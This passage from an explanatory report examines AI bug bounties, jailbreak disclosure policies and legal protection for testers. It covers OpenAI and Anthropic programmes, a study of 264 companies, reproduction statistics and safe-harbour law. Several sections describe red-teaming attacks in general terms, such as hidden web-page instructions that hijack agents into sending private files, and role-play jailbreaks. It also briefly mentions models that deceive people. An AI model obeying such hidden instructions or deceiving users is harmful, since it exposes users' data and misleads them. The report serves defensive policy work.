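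Anthropic is the most likely to pay Ines. Its published policy encouraged reports on the safety of its model Claude, and its bounty focused on universal jailbreaks. But she would need an invitation to take part, and her jailbreak would have to work on a range of forbidden questions. If it worked only on questions about this poison, Anthropic would probably want to know about it but might not pay.

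None of the three offers a permanent reward, open to anyone, for reporting a single dangerous jailbreak, even though that seems to be the kind of flaw an ordinary user is most likely to come across.

### A study of 264 AI companies

Piao, Li and Woods looked for policies on reporting flaws at 264 companies with AI products, which they identified from the research firm Gartner's lists in nine product categories. They searched bounty platforms, the security files that many websites publish, and the web, and found 168 policies, some of them no more than an email address.

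Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant passages into 422 pieces and sorted them by theme. Two researchers first sorted the same random sample of 100 pieces separately, with strong agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.816), and one researcher then sorted the rest. Failure-First's methods for grading models' answers agreed with each other far less, but deciding whether a policy excludes jailbreaks is much easier than deciding whether a model has given dangerous help. The researchers also compared old and new versions of the policies and found 205 changes concerning AI.

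Thirty-six percent of the companies had no way for outsiders to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a bounty, including ten companies with private programmes, and 16% invited reports but didn't pay for them. The rest gave only a contact address.

The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data that should be off limits | 9 | 0 |
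| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies readily accept reports of a flaw that breaks an ordinary security rule, such as keeping customers' data apart, but are much more reluctant when the model has only produced bad output. The study's percentages can mislead because they leave out companies that didn't mention a flaw. For example, the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaking represents three of the 11 companies that mentioned it, out of 264 in the sample.

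Eight of the companies that explained an exclusion said nobody had shown a real effect on security. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, five said they couldn't reliably reproduce the problem, and two said they couldn't patch it.

The researchers found public rewards for AI flaws at 33 companies. Twenty paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more, and four paid less. No company offered more for an AI flaw than its maximum for a traditional one.

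The study sorts the companies into three groups. It calls 46 proactive because they said how to report AI flaws, though eight of these, including OpenAI at the time, only pointed people to a separate channel that paid nothing. Just nine, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, supported people looking for AI flaws, for instance with testing guides or clear examples. Another 115 companies did not address the subject, and 103 were "restrictive".

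That last label is a little harsh. Only seven of the 103 had refused AI reports. The other 96 had no reporting channel at all, and many of those may be young companies that haven't set one up yet. Companies may also fix AI flaws even if their policies don't mention them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy but had fixed one that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection.

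Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving these companies. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, yet only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news stories, so it probably overrepresents embarrassing answers relative to unpublicized data thefts. The researchers recommend that companies at least track offensive or false answers, though they don't conclude that companies should pay bounties for them. Tracking seems right, since many complaints about the same kind of answer may reveal a problem that isn't visible from any one of them.

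A study of published policies can't show what companies do with the reports they get or what happens in private programmes. The study's data ends only the month after OpenAI opened its first biology bounty, and some of its details are already out of date. Most obviously, OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty seven months after the data ends.

### Which programmes publish enough to judge

To judge whether a bounty works, outsiders need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, what counted as success and how many succeeded. Anthropic published all of this for its public challenge in February 2025, although the hours were an estimate. The DEF CON organisers also released the conversations, so other researchers could check the grading.

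OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty is harder to judge. It has rewarded 409 flaws, so people are finding real problems, but that total doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many reports OpenAI had to read to find them. curl published both its confirmed flaws and its total reports. Without the same figures from OpenAI, outsiders can't work out what a valid report costs the company or whether the higher rewards of November 2026 will bring in better reports.

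OpenAI has published the rules and rewards for its biology bounties and its Safety Bug Bounty, but apparently no results. The biology programme has run in some form since July 2025 and concerns one of the most serious risks that AI companies worry about. Its participants have signed agreements that stop them from publishing the results themselves.

There is good reason to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, at least until OpenAI has fixed it. At the end of each round, the company could still publish how many people took part, how many hours they spent and whether anyone claimed the $25,000, since this information wouldn't help an attacker much.

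## Which steps of a bug bounty transfer to AI models

Years before Anthropic or OpenAI offered money for a jailbreak, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI companies should offer bounties for flaws peculiar to AI, and whether a government or charity could pay when a company wouldn't. They also raised two questions that nobody has really settled. One is what the equivalent of a software patch is for an AI system. The other is whether people should simply assume that AI systems are vulnerable, in which case reporting each new flaw privately may be pointless.

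Two years later, a larger group with the same lead authors went further in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), recommending that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems. But they warned that there was "not a perfect analogy" between security flaws and the limitations of AI systems. Developers would have to work out how to judge reports, how much to pay and how to handle fixes, and there might be too few bounty hunters to provide much assurance.

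The table compares the steps of a bounty in ordinary software and in AI.

| Step | Ordinary software | AI model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting strangers | Anyone can visit the website | Anyone can use a public chatbot | Transfers |
| Setting the scope | A flaw breaks a rule the owner already has | The owner may have no rule until it writes one | Transfers with changes |
| Reproducing a report | Repeat the steps, usually once | Repeat them many times and count | Transfers with changes |
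| Spotting duplicates | Two reports point to the same faulty code | Many wordings may share one cause | Transfers with changes |
| Rating severity | A public formula gives a score | Harm depends on what people could find elsewhere | Fails for dangerous information |
| Setting the reward | Compete with what criminals pay | Much of the harm has no market price | Transfers with changes |
| Checking the repair | Repeat the steps after the patch | The old wording may fail while the cause remains | Fails for the model itself |

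The open invitation is the easiest step to transfer to AI models. Anthropic's public challenge showed that strangers can get past a company's defences, and the company doesn't need to know anything about them beforehand.

### Scope: which rule did the model break?

The shop had meant customers to see only their own invoices, so when Tomas, the hypothetical bounty hunter, read a stranger's invoice, he didn't have to persuade the shop that this was a flaw. AI developers often lack such a rule. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues noted that people often find it difficult to specify in advance what they want from an AI system.

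Even a rule that seems clear can be disputed. In the detective-novel example, the chatbot only said which suspects had alibis, so a literal-minded triager could argue that it never revealed the murderer.

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw as something that allows a violation of an "explicit or implicit policy", which would cover the alibis. This definition suits their project, a form that sends one report to several organisations, because no money depends on whether a report meets it. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements that others may dispute. If a bounty paid for breaches of implicit policies, hunters and triagers would spend much of their time arguing about unwritten rules.

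A company can avoid some of these arguments by ignoring how the model failed and looking only at the result. Under this approach, which Piao and colleagues describe, a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker used a database command or asked a chatbot for the data. Companies seem comfortable with this approach. Those in the study accepted AI flaws in 29 of the 32 cases where their policies described the flaws by the security goal they violated, such as control over who can see data.

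For other flaws, the company has to write a rule precise enough for a stranger to use. The travel site Skyscanner excludes some issues as "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Tomas couldn't tell from that phrase alone whether his next discovery was worth a week of work.

### Reproduction and the half-the-time rule

A triager needs a success rate for an attack on an AI agent, because the agent might obey a hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. By contrast, a shop's website with a bug might show the wrong invoice every time a tester changes the invoice number. For attacks that hijack a victim's agent, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires the behaviour to recur at least 50% of the time.

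OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many trials to run. Suppose the triager runs ten and accepts the report if at least five work. If each trial works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum, for every k from 5 to 10, of

C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k)

The table also shows what happens with 100 trials and a pass mark of 50.

| True success rate | Passes with 5 of 10 | Passes with 50 of 100 |
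|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | Almost never |
| 40% | 37% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 98% |

With ten trials, chance often decides whether a flaw passes. A flaw with a true rate of 40% should fail but passes more than a third of the time, while one with a true rate of 60% should pass but fails about one time in six. With a hundred trials, chance matters much less unless the true rate is very close to the threshold.

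The threshold itself may also be in the wrong place. A flaw that works once in 100 tries would almost never pass, yet an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Someone who wants to hijack agents can hide an instruction on a web page once and wait. If 10,000 agents read the page, he will hijack about 100 of them.

A high threshold is still reasonable for OpenAI. A triager would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-100 flaw at least once, and triage is already expensive. A direct attacker who needs many tries also gives the company more chances to notice. If each failed try carries a 5% risk that the company suspends the account, the attacker has only about a 17% chance of getting the same flaw to work before the suspension. The attacker can open another account, but that takes effort.

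A fairer rule would accept less reliable attacks when the harm is greater. A 5% chance of emptying someone's bank account matters more than a 60% chance of sending a silly email. The company could ask hunters for a script and a log of all their attempts, including failures, so that software could repeat the trials with little effort.

The triager also has to test the same setup the hunter used. Longpre and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Claude comes in several versions and modes, and that people reach it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. To fix a flaw, developers need to know which of these the hunter used. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the study asked only for the model's name, or left hunters to add the rest in their own words. A triager could easily reject a genuine flaw after trying it on the wrong version.

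Models can also mislead hunters by making up a convincing secret. An older version of OpenAI's security bounty rules warns about this and excludes cases in which a model only pretends to reveal secrets or to be a computer. Hunters who thought they had broken out of the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code had to include technical details of the machine they had reached. Stolen data is simpler to check. ITPro reports that in the Safety Bug Bounty, hunters may use only their own test accounts as victims. Tomas can put an invented file in one account and show that his attack delivers that exact file to another, because a model is very unlikely to have guessed its contents.

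### When two jailbreaks are the same flaw

Duplicate reports are harder to identify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software bugs. If one hunter reports invoice 5013 and another reports invoice 5014, the shop can see that both come from the same missing check. Jailbreaks have no line of code to compare. If one red-teamer asks the publisher's chatbot to play the author in a radio interview and another asks for a podcast, most people would call that one flaw. It's much less clear whether a third red-teamer who gets the same answer by asking for a poem has found a different one.

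Researchers who collect attacks on AI have faced similar problems, though they weren't deciding whom to pay. The crudest method is to compare the text. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats a prompt from one collection as a version of a prompt in another if their first 150 characters match. This worked for cleaning a dataset, but a bounty hunter who knew the rule could evade it by adding a new opening sentence.

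*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful add-ons for AI agents, shows how little such checks for duplicates catch. It started with 8,414 records. Removing identical copies left 7,562, and ignoring differences such as blank lines removed only 23 more. It also groups add-ons with similar structures, but it does not combine the three kinds of similarity into one definition of "same attack".

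At the other extreme, a company could compare the tricks behind the attacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts jailbreaks into 17 mechanisms and assigns each attack to the one that matters most. Paying once per mechanism would be simple, but a maximum of 17 payments is probably far too few. The list also covers only single-message attacks, so it would exclude the six-message attack on the detective novel.

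A method from *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) falls in between. It breaks each jailbreak into components, ignores any that every jailbreak shares, and measures how far two jailbreaks overlap:

overlap = components in both ÷ components in either

Suppose the first jailbreak asks the chatbot to play the author and asks about one suspect per message. The second does the same in French, and the third asks for a poem. The first two share two of three components, so their overlap is 2/3, while the third has nothing in common with either. To find how many separate jailbreaks these amount to, the method squares the number of jailbreaks and divides by the sum of all the overlaps, counting each jailbreak's overlap with itself as 1. (This assumes that all three carry equal weight.)

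3² ÷ (3 + 2 × 2/3) ≈ 2.1

A bounty could use the same idea to pay the second hunter a third of the normal reward. But hunters would then have a reason to add useless components to their jailbreaks, since the use of French counts as new even if it has no effect. The triager would have to remove each component in turn and check whether the attack still works.

A company could also test whether two reports are duplicates by checking whether one repair stops both attacks. This resembles what software companies do, and OpenAI's older rules promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability that led to a change in code or configuration. But hunters would have to wait for the repair, and a company that blocked every request to play a character could declare dozens of different reports duplicates. Whichever rule a company picks, it should publish the rule with a few worked examples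 before the first report arrives.

One jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a hunter has to tell each company separately. Bounty programs usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so the hunter could collect a reward from each company for the same jailbreak, or report it to all of them without knowing that someone else already had.

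### Severity depends on what people already know

A jailbreak that produces a recipe for poison does not affect the company's data or systems, so a triager who followed CVSS version 3.1 literally would score it 0 out of 10.

A jailbreak's severity depends on how much the answer adds to what the user could have found elsewhere. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty therefore excludes information that is easy to find with a search engine, but how easy it is to find depends on who is searching. Suppose a trained chemist has a 60% chance of making a certain poison from textbooks and a 62% chance with the model's help, while a beginner's chance rises from 1% to 6%. The same answer adds two percentage points for the chemist and five for the beginner, and there are many more beginners. A chemist doing the triage might underrate the jailbreak because the answer looked obvious to her.

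Those percentages are invented. To measure the real ones, someone would have to give comparable groups a safe version of the task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. That study would cost far more than the reward, and its result could soon be out of date. If a competitor released a free model that answered the question without a jailbreak, the flaw would add very little. A more capable version of the same model could make the flaw add more.

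According to Piao and colleagues, Google's policy describes assessing impact and probability separately. That is sensible, but someone still has to estimate how likely a poisoner is to use the answer. For now, severity scores for dangerous information are expert opinions, and a programme should present them as such. Stolen data is easier to score, because a triager can rate it much as she would data leaked from a website.

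### What a flaw is worth, and to whom

Software bounties compete with criminals for flaws to some extent. The prices a tester cited to Axios for unpublished software flaws are at least six times the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what attackers earn from hijacked agents, but the sums could be large. Suppose 2,000 agents read a page with a hidden instruction, half of them follow it, and the attacker makes $20 from each. He earns $20,000, more than twice the top reward of $7,500, and can do it again the next day. An honest hunter would still take the reward, because it is legal and doesn't involve stealing from anyone. The reward therefore has to be high enough to make the search worthwhile, but it doesn't have to match the criminal's income.

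The comparison fails for weapons, because a terrorist wouldn't sell a jailbreak to OpenAI at any price. The company is instead paying other people to find it first. It also has reason to pay too little, because most of the harm from a poisoning would fall on people who were never its customers. That strengthens the case for the outside funders that Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018. In software, an outside fund has already paid people who found flaws in curl. A government could add to developers' rewards for the most dangerous findings, or pay for flaws in free models whose makers have no budget for a bounty.

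Badly designed rewards can also do damage, and Brundage and colleagues warned about perverse incentives in 2020. Paying for every jailbreak encourages hunters to split one discovery into several reports. If the program pays only for universal jailbreaks, a hunter whose jailbreak works on eight questions out of ten has a reason to keep quiet about it while she tries to make it work on the other two.

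### Blocking the wording or removing the cause

The shop's triager could confirm a repair by repeating Tomas's steps, but that check is much weaker for a model. If the publisher responded to the detective-novel jailbreak by blocking the words "radio interview", the original attack would stop working and the triager would close the report, but someone could get around the block by asking for a podcast instead.

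Retraining the model may fix more of the underlying cause, but its effects are hard to predict. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models with the same training can be vulnerable to different attacks. A new version could therefore resist the reported jailbreak by chance and be vulnerable to one that the old version resisted. If the hunter's exact prompt no longer works, that is poor evidence that the flaw has been fixed.

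A better check would use new variations on the attack, written by someone who took no part in the repair. Staff would also have to ask the model harmless questions, since a model that refuses everything is secure but useless. The prototype Anthropic tested in 2024 refused too many of them. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues asked how developers should weigh robustness against accuracy and cost, and companies give different answers. Under its policy, GitHub accepts some risks as a trade-off between security and usability, according to Piao and colleagues.

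Even a good check leaves doubt, because the true success rate could still be nearly 3% after 100 new attempts all fail. At that rate, an attacker with 100 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer also can't repair copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

Companies sometimes leave flaws in place for less technical reasons. Piao and colleagues mention an earlier team that told several companies their language software could be attacked with text changes invisible to readers. The team got little response, and most of the companies didn't fix the problem at the time.

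In 2020, Brundage and colleagues thought a bounty should sometimes pay for a flaw that nobody knows how to fix, because telling users accurately about a system's limits is valuable in itself. OpenAI wants reports to its Safety Bug Bounty to describe problems with clear remedies. That keeps the programme manageable, but makes it least likely to pay for the flaws that are hardest to fix. Paying for the information and tracking the repair separately would suit AI better.

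### Flaws that fit and flaws that don't

Not every flaw runs into all of these problems.

| Flaw | Does it break a clear rule? | What would convince a triager? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text makes an agent send private files to a stranger | Yes | The hunter's own test file arrives in another account | Make the agent ask before sending |
| One customer can read another's chats | Yes | A demonstration with two test accounts | Correct the access check |
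| A jailbreak gives dangerous information | Usually | Repeated answers that an expert judges useful | Filters or retraining, often partial |
| The model treats some groups unfairly | Rarely | Results from many cases and an agreed measure of fairness | Change the training data or the product, with uncertain results |
| The model deceives people | Sometimes | Evidence that it wasn't simply mistaken | Often unknown |
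| The model can help make a weapon | No, since an ability isn't an error | Careful measurement with safeguards off | Restrict access or try to remove the ability |

The first two fit well because they have a victim, a boundary and something to steal. The developer can also fix the hijacked agent without making the model harder to fool, by having the software around it ask the user's permission before any file leaves the account. Users may click "yes" out of habit, but a triager can at least check that the question appears.

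Bias is a poor fit for bug bounties because a single answer rarely proves it. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some biases come to light only after a lot of analysis, such as the racial bias that researchers found in an algorithm affecting millions of patients. Few bounty hunters would do that work for only a chance of being paid. Twitter's contest succeeded partly because the company published the program's code and the program did one narrow thing.

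A hunter who reports deception has to show more than a false statement, because models often make mistakes. The text a model produces while reasoning might help, but the Safety Bug Bounty treats a model's disclosure of proprietary information about its reasoning as a flaw itself. The hunter would do better with the company's cooperation than with only a public account.

Bug bounties are barely suited to dangerous capabilities. A model's ability to explain how to grow a pathogen is a result of its training, not a malfunction, and a single conversation can't establish how extensive that ability is. Measuring it takes time, expert knowledge and access to the model with its safeguards off, and no company will give strangers that access.

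### The case for narrow prizes

A defender of AI bounties could reply that most of these difficulties disappear if the company offers a prize for one precise achievement. For example, the GPT-5 round of OpenAI's biology bounty required a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten set questions from a clean chat.

This format simplifies several steps. The ten questions define the scope, and experts can judge how dangerous the answers would be before the round opens, instead of arguing over each report. Staff can reproduce a successful attack by pasting the prompt into a new chat. Only the first complete success earns the main prize, so staff have less need to decide whether a later one is a duplicate. OpenAI can pay the winner before anyone knows how to fix the model.

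OpenAI's fixed test of ten questions is a good answer, and the most practical so far, to the question of how to pay for jailbreaks, but it also limits what people look for. A prize for a single prompt doesn't reward attacks that take several messages. A jailbreak that works on only one of the ten questions might be enough for a real poisoner, but it would earn at most one of OpenAI's smaller, discretionary awards. The prize also gives no one a reason to test dangerous questions that aren't on the list. A win shows that the safeguards failed, but not how much harm would follow, because getting answers to all ten questions isn't the same as making a weapon.

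Paying only the first winner can hide how many weaknesses there are. If Anthropic had stopped its public challenge after the first of the four winners, it might have fixed one weakness and missed the rest.

Prizes also do little about bias or deception, because a company can't write a fixed test for a problem it hasn't yet learned to recognise. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) write that bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", who should also put more effort into finding flaws before release. Brundage and colleagues called in 2020 for a way to report problems that existing measures miss. A company could do this by setting aside part of its prize money for reports that don't pass the official test but worry its experts, although hunters would then have to trust the company's judgement again.

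## Legal protection for testers and the handling of their reports

Someone who finds a jailbreak outside the scope of every bounty gets no reward, and may have broken the company's rules just by looking for it. Ines, the hypothetical chemist, would not have the permission that a developer gives to testers it invites if she opened an ordinary account and spent a week asking a public chatbot about poisons. The company could close her account or perhaps sue her under two American laws, and in some cases a prosecutor could charge her.

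### What an uninvited tester risks

Losing the account is probably the most likely outcome for a tester. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers had lost access at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work. The paper compared seven developers in March 2024 and found an appeals process at only three.

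A suspension can also end a researcher's unrelated work on the same model. Longpre and colleagues say fear of suspension leads researchers to choose less sensitive subjects, and that some may share their findings only with close contacts. Their evidence comes from informal conversations among people who did the research anyway, so it leaves out anyone the rules deterred completely.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have. How the law applies is complicated when a tester is allowed to use a chatbot but not to jailbreak it. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, OpenAI alleged in its motion to dismiss that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

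Many CFAA violations are also crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, while avoiding harm and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. Tomas, the hypothetical bounty hunter, would probably qualify if he showed that a hidden instruction makes an AI agent leak files. A researcher studying whether a chatbot gives women worse medical advice might not, because she isn't looking for a security flaw.

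Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but had still not received any in January 2026. The policy also does not stop a company from suing.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Terms of service aren't a technical measure, as the Hacking Policy Council (2024) pointed out to the US Copyright Office, but breaking them often leads a company to impose one. Suppose the company notices Ines's questions and blocks her, so she opens a second account and connects through a proxy server to disguise her location. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for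 AI Researchers* reports that blocked researchers sometimes have to do this to continue their work, and that it carries some legal risk. Breaking section 1201 wilfully and for financial gain can be a crime, which might worry a tester who hopes for a reward.

### The request for an AI exemption

Every three years the Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from the ban in section 1201. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of a type of work over the next three years (Federal Register, 2024). Security research already has legal protection under section 1201. In the round that ended in October 2024, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported a new exemption for research on AI "trustworthiness", such as whether a model's answers are biased, sexually explicit or infringe copyright.

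The office refused the exemption. Its head, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns", according to the rule, which Levy quotes in *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. An official told reporters that the office was taking no position on whether the research was a good idea, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

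This outcome was better for researchers than it sounds, because if section 1201 isn't the obstacle to their work, some of their methods may not violate it. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that the law probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research with purposes other than security.

The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine again, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. It has grouped that exemption and the remaining requests into ten classes, and supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence. AI research that isn't security research will therefore have no exemption of its own until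 October 2027 at the earliest.

### Two kinds of safe harbour

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to people who do good-faith research and follow the company's disclosure rules.

- *Legal safe harbour*: the developer won't sue. It treats the research as authorised under the CFAA, makes no claim under the DMCA and waives any of its own terms that forbid the research.
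- *Technical safe harbour*: the developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and restores any account it has suspended by mistake.

In return, Ines would test only systems in scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. Both of the company's promises would cover testing for any behaviour its usage policy forbids, so they would protect work on jailbreaks and hate speech as well as on stolen data.

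The technical promise is harder to keep. A judge can look back at what Ines did with a poison recipe, but the company's software has to block her or let her continue while her messages still look like a poisoner's. The proposal has two solutions. The first is for universities or non-profits to vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for researchers who study Meta's social media data. The second is an independent appeal after a suspension. Vetting would let Ines work without interruption, but a developer might accept only universities that don't criticise it. Anyone can appeal, but Ines could lose weeks of work while she waits.

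In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, so a researcher had to rely on the goodwill of the company she might embarrass. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

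### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action over it and make limited exceptions to their terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work.

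HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* says that the promise covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, and that a company can't withdraw it retroactively. It also says a company shouldn't decide alone that a tester acted in bad faith. If the two sides disagree, HackerOne tells them to consult best practices and standards, but this still leaves no one to settle the dispute.

Companies have to switch on HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary security research is on by default in new programmes. Tomas can check a company's page for a badge showing whether it has adopted either. Neither safe harbour widens the scope of a bounty. HackerOne's announcement includes no specific promise to keep testers' accounts open, although the exceptions to the terms might have that effect.

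A company can give up its own right to sue, but not anyone else's.

| Who might act | Example | Can the developer's promise prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | It sues Ines or closes her account | Yes, if the promise covers both |
| Another company | Tomas's hijacked agent enters that company's email system | No, but the developer can confirm that it authorised the work on its own product |
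| A user | A test exposes the user's private messages | No |
| A prosecutor | An image generator produces sexual images of children | No |

HackerOne's version applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls. Many businesses build products on Anthropic's Claude, so permission from Anthropic wouldn't necessarily protect Tomas from legal action by one of those businesses. GitHub reduces this risk in its bounty. Before it shares even anonymous details from a report with another affected company, it gets that company's commitment not to take legal action against the hunter. It shares the hunter's name only if the hunter agrees in writing.

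A company cannot authorise testers to commit a crime, and some countries ban certain content regardless of why someone had a model generate it. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue clear guidelines and, where appropriate, protect responsible testing, possibly by statute. A statute would be more secure than the Justice Department's policy, which a later administration could change.

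### Should protection depend on a certificate?

Britain has drafted a legal defence that only certified people could use. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the security research project disclose.io, the draft covers UK nationals with chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council, which also awards the titles that CHECK testers need. The newsletter, which favours wider protection for researchers, cites an estimate that about 300 of 69,600 professionals would qualify. The defence would cover scanning systems but not attacking them.

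A police officer can check a tester's certificate in minutes, while deciding whether someone acted in good faith may take months. Certificates also make it harder for a criminal who is caught to claim that he was doing research. The issuing body can withdraw a certificate for misconduct, which gives certified testers a reason to behave well.

But a certificate shows only that its holder once met a standard. A chartered tester can still misuse people's data or blackmail a company, and testers don't need a certificate to follow the rules. A rule like the British one would also exclude most bounty hunters, and it would protect few AI specialists because their field has no recognised certificate. Longpre and colleagues argue that protection should depend on how people test rather than who they are, an argument first made about research on social media.

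For products that anyone can use, it seems better to judge testers by their conduct, since the law can still punish those who steal data or threaten a company. Advance checks make more sense for the technical safe harbour, because the company must choose whose accounts to exempt from automatic blocking before it has seen how those testers behave. Even then, a university could vouch for Ines without making her pass an exam.

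### When one flaw affects several companies

Suppose Ines's jailbreak works on three companies' chatbots. This can happen when developers train their models on some of the same data, or when several products run on one underlying model. A company that adapts another developer's model can also inherit its flaws.

Since the developers may not tell one another, Ines has to find out where each of them takes reports. In a 2026 study of 12 reporting systems, Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two asked whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although the people who receive reports said they needed this to decide what to fix first. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting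 them.

If Ines publishes her jailbreak, anyone can copy it before the companies have a fix, and they may never have a complete one. If she tells only the companies, a school about to buy one of the chatbots can't take the flaw into account, and a fourth developer might release a model with the same weakness.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, but it works only while nobody else finds the flaw. If somebody else has a 5% chance of discovering the jailbreak in any given week, the chance that this happens within 13 weeks, or about 90 days, is

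1 − 0.95^13 ≈ 0.49

AI tools make that more likely. According to *Policy Pulse*, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that the usual 90 days reflects how long companies need to fix flaws. Fixes take about as long as before, but AI now finds flaws much faster.

When a jailbreak can't be fully fixed, Ines's choice of what to publish matters more than her timing. She could name the affected products, say how often the attack works and advise users what not to trust the chatbots with, but leave out the jailbreak's wording. Other researchers couldn't check her result without the wording, so she might share the full version privately with a few of them. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found no agreement among researchers about whether to release findings, methods or prompts, or whether to warn the company first.

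Company rules on publishing findings vary. Under its policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing, according to CyberScoop. Participants in some private bounties sign stricter agreements.

### One form for every recipient

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper that Longpre also led, argued that developers can't find every serious flaw themselves and should make it easier for outsiders to report them. It called for standardized reports, legal protection for the people who send them, and a better way to get each report to everyone affected. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbour.

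FLARE-AI, released in 2026, is an attempt to build the reporting part. It accepts any kind of AI flaw, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions come next. If the third answer is yes, the form directs the user to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.

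A full FLARE-AI report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory, because companies wanted detail and reporters wanted a short form. Ines selects the affected models, and FLARE-AI shows her the policies they may have broken and suggests where to send the report. It then produces a file that recipients' software can read and sort. She can download the file and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

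The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Some of the terms confused them, and they wanted an "unknown" option for questions they couldn't answer, so the team changed the form. These trials were a useful test of the form's design, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or speeds up triage.

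Wider distribution also makes a leak more likely. If Ines sends a working jailbreak to 30 organisations and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. She would do better to send the exact wording only to the three affected developers and a general description to everyone else.

When Ines reports the flaw to all three developers, she also tells each of them that someone has broken its rules, and perhaps only one has promised not to sue. FLARE-AI doesn't require her name, but if she includes the exact prompt so the developers can reproduce the flaw, one that keeps logs could search for the prompt and find her account.

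## Dividing the work between certified testers and bounties

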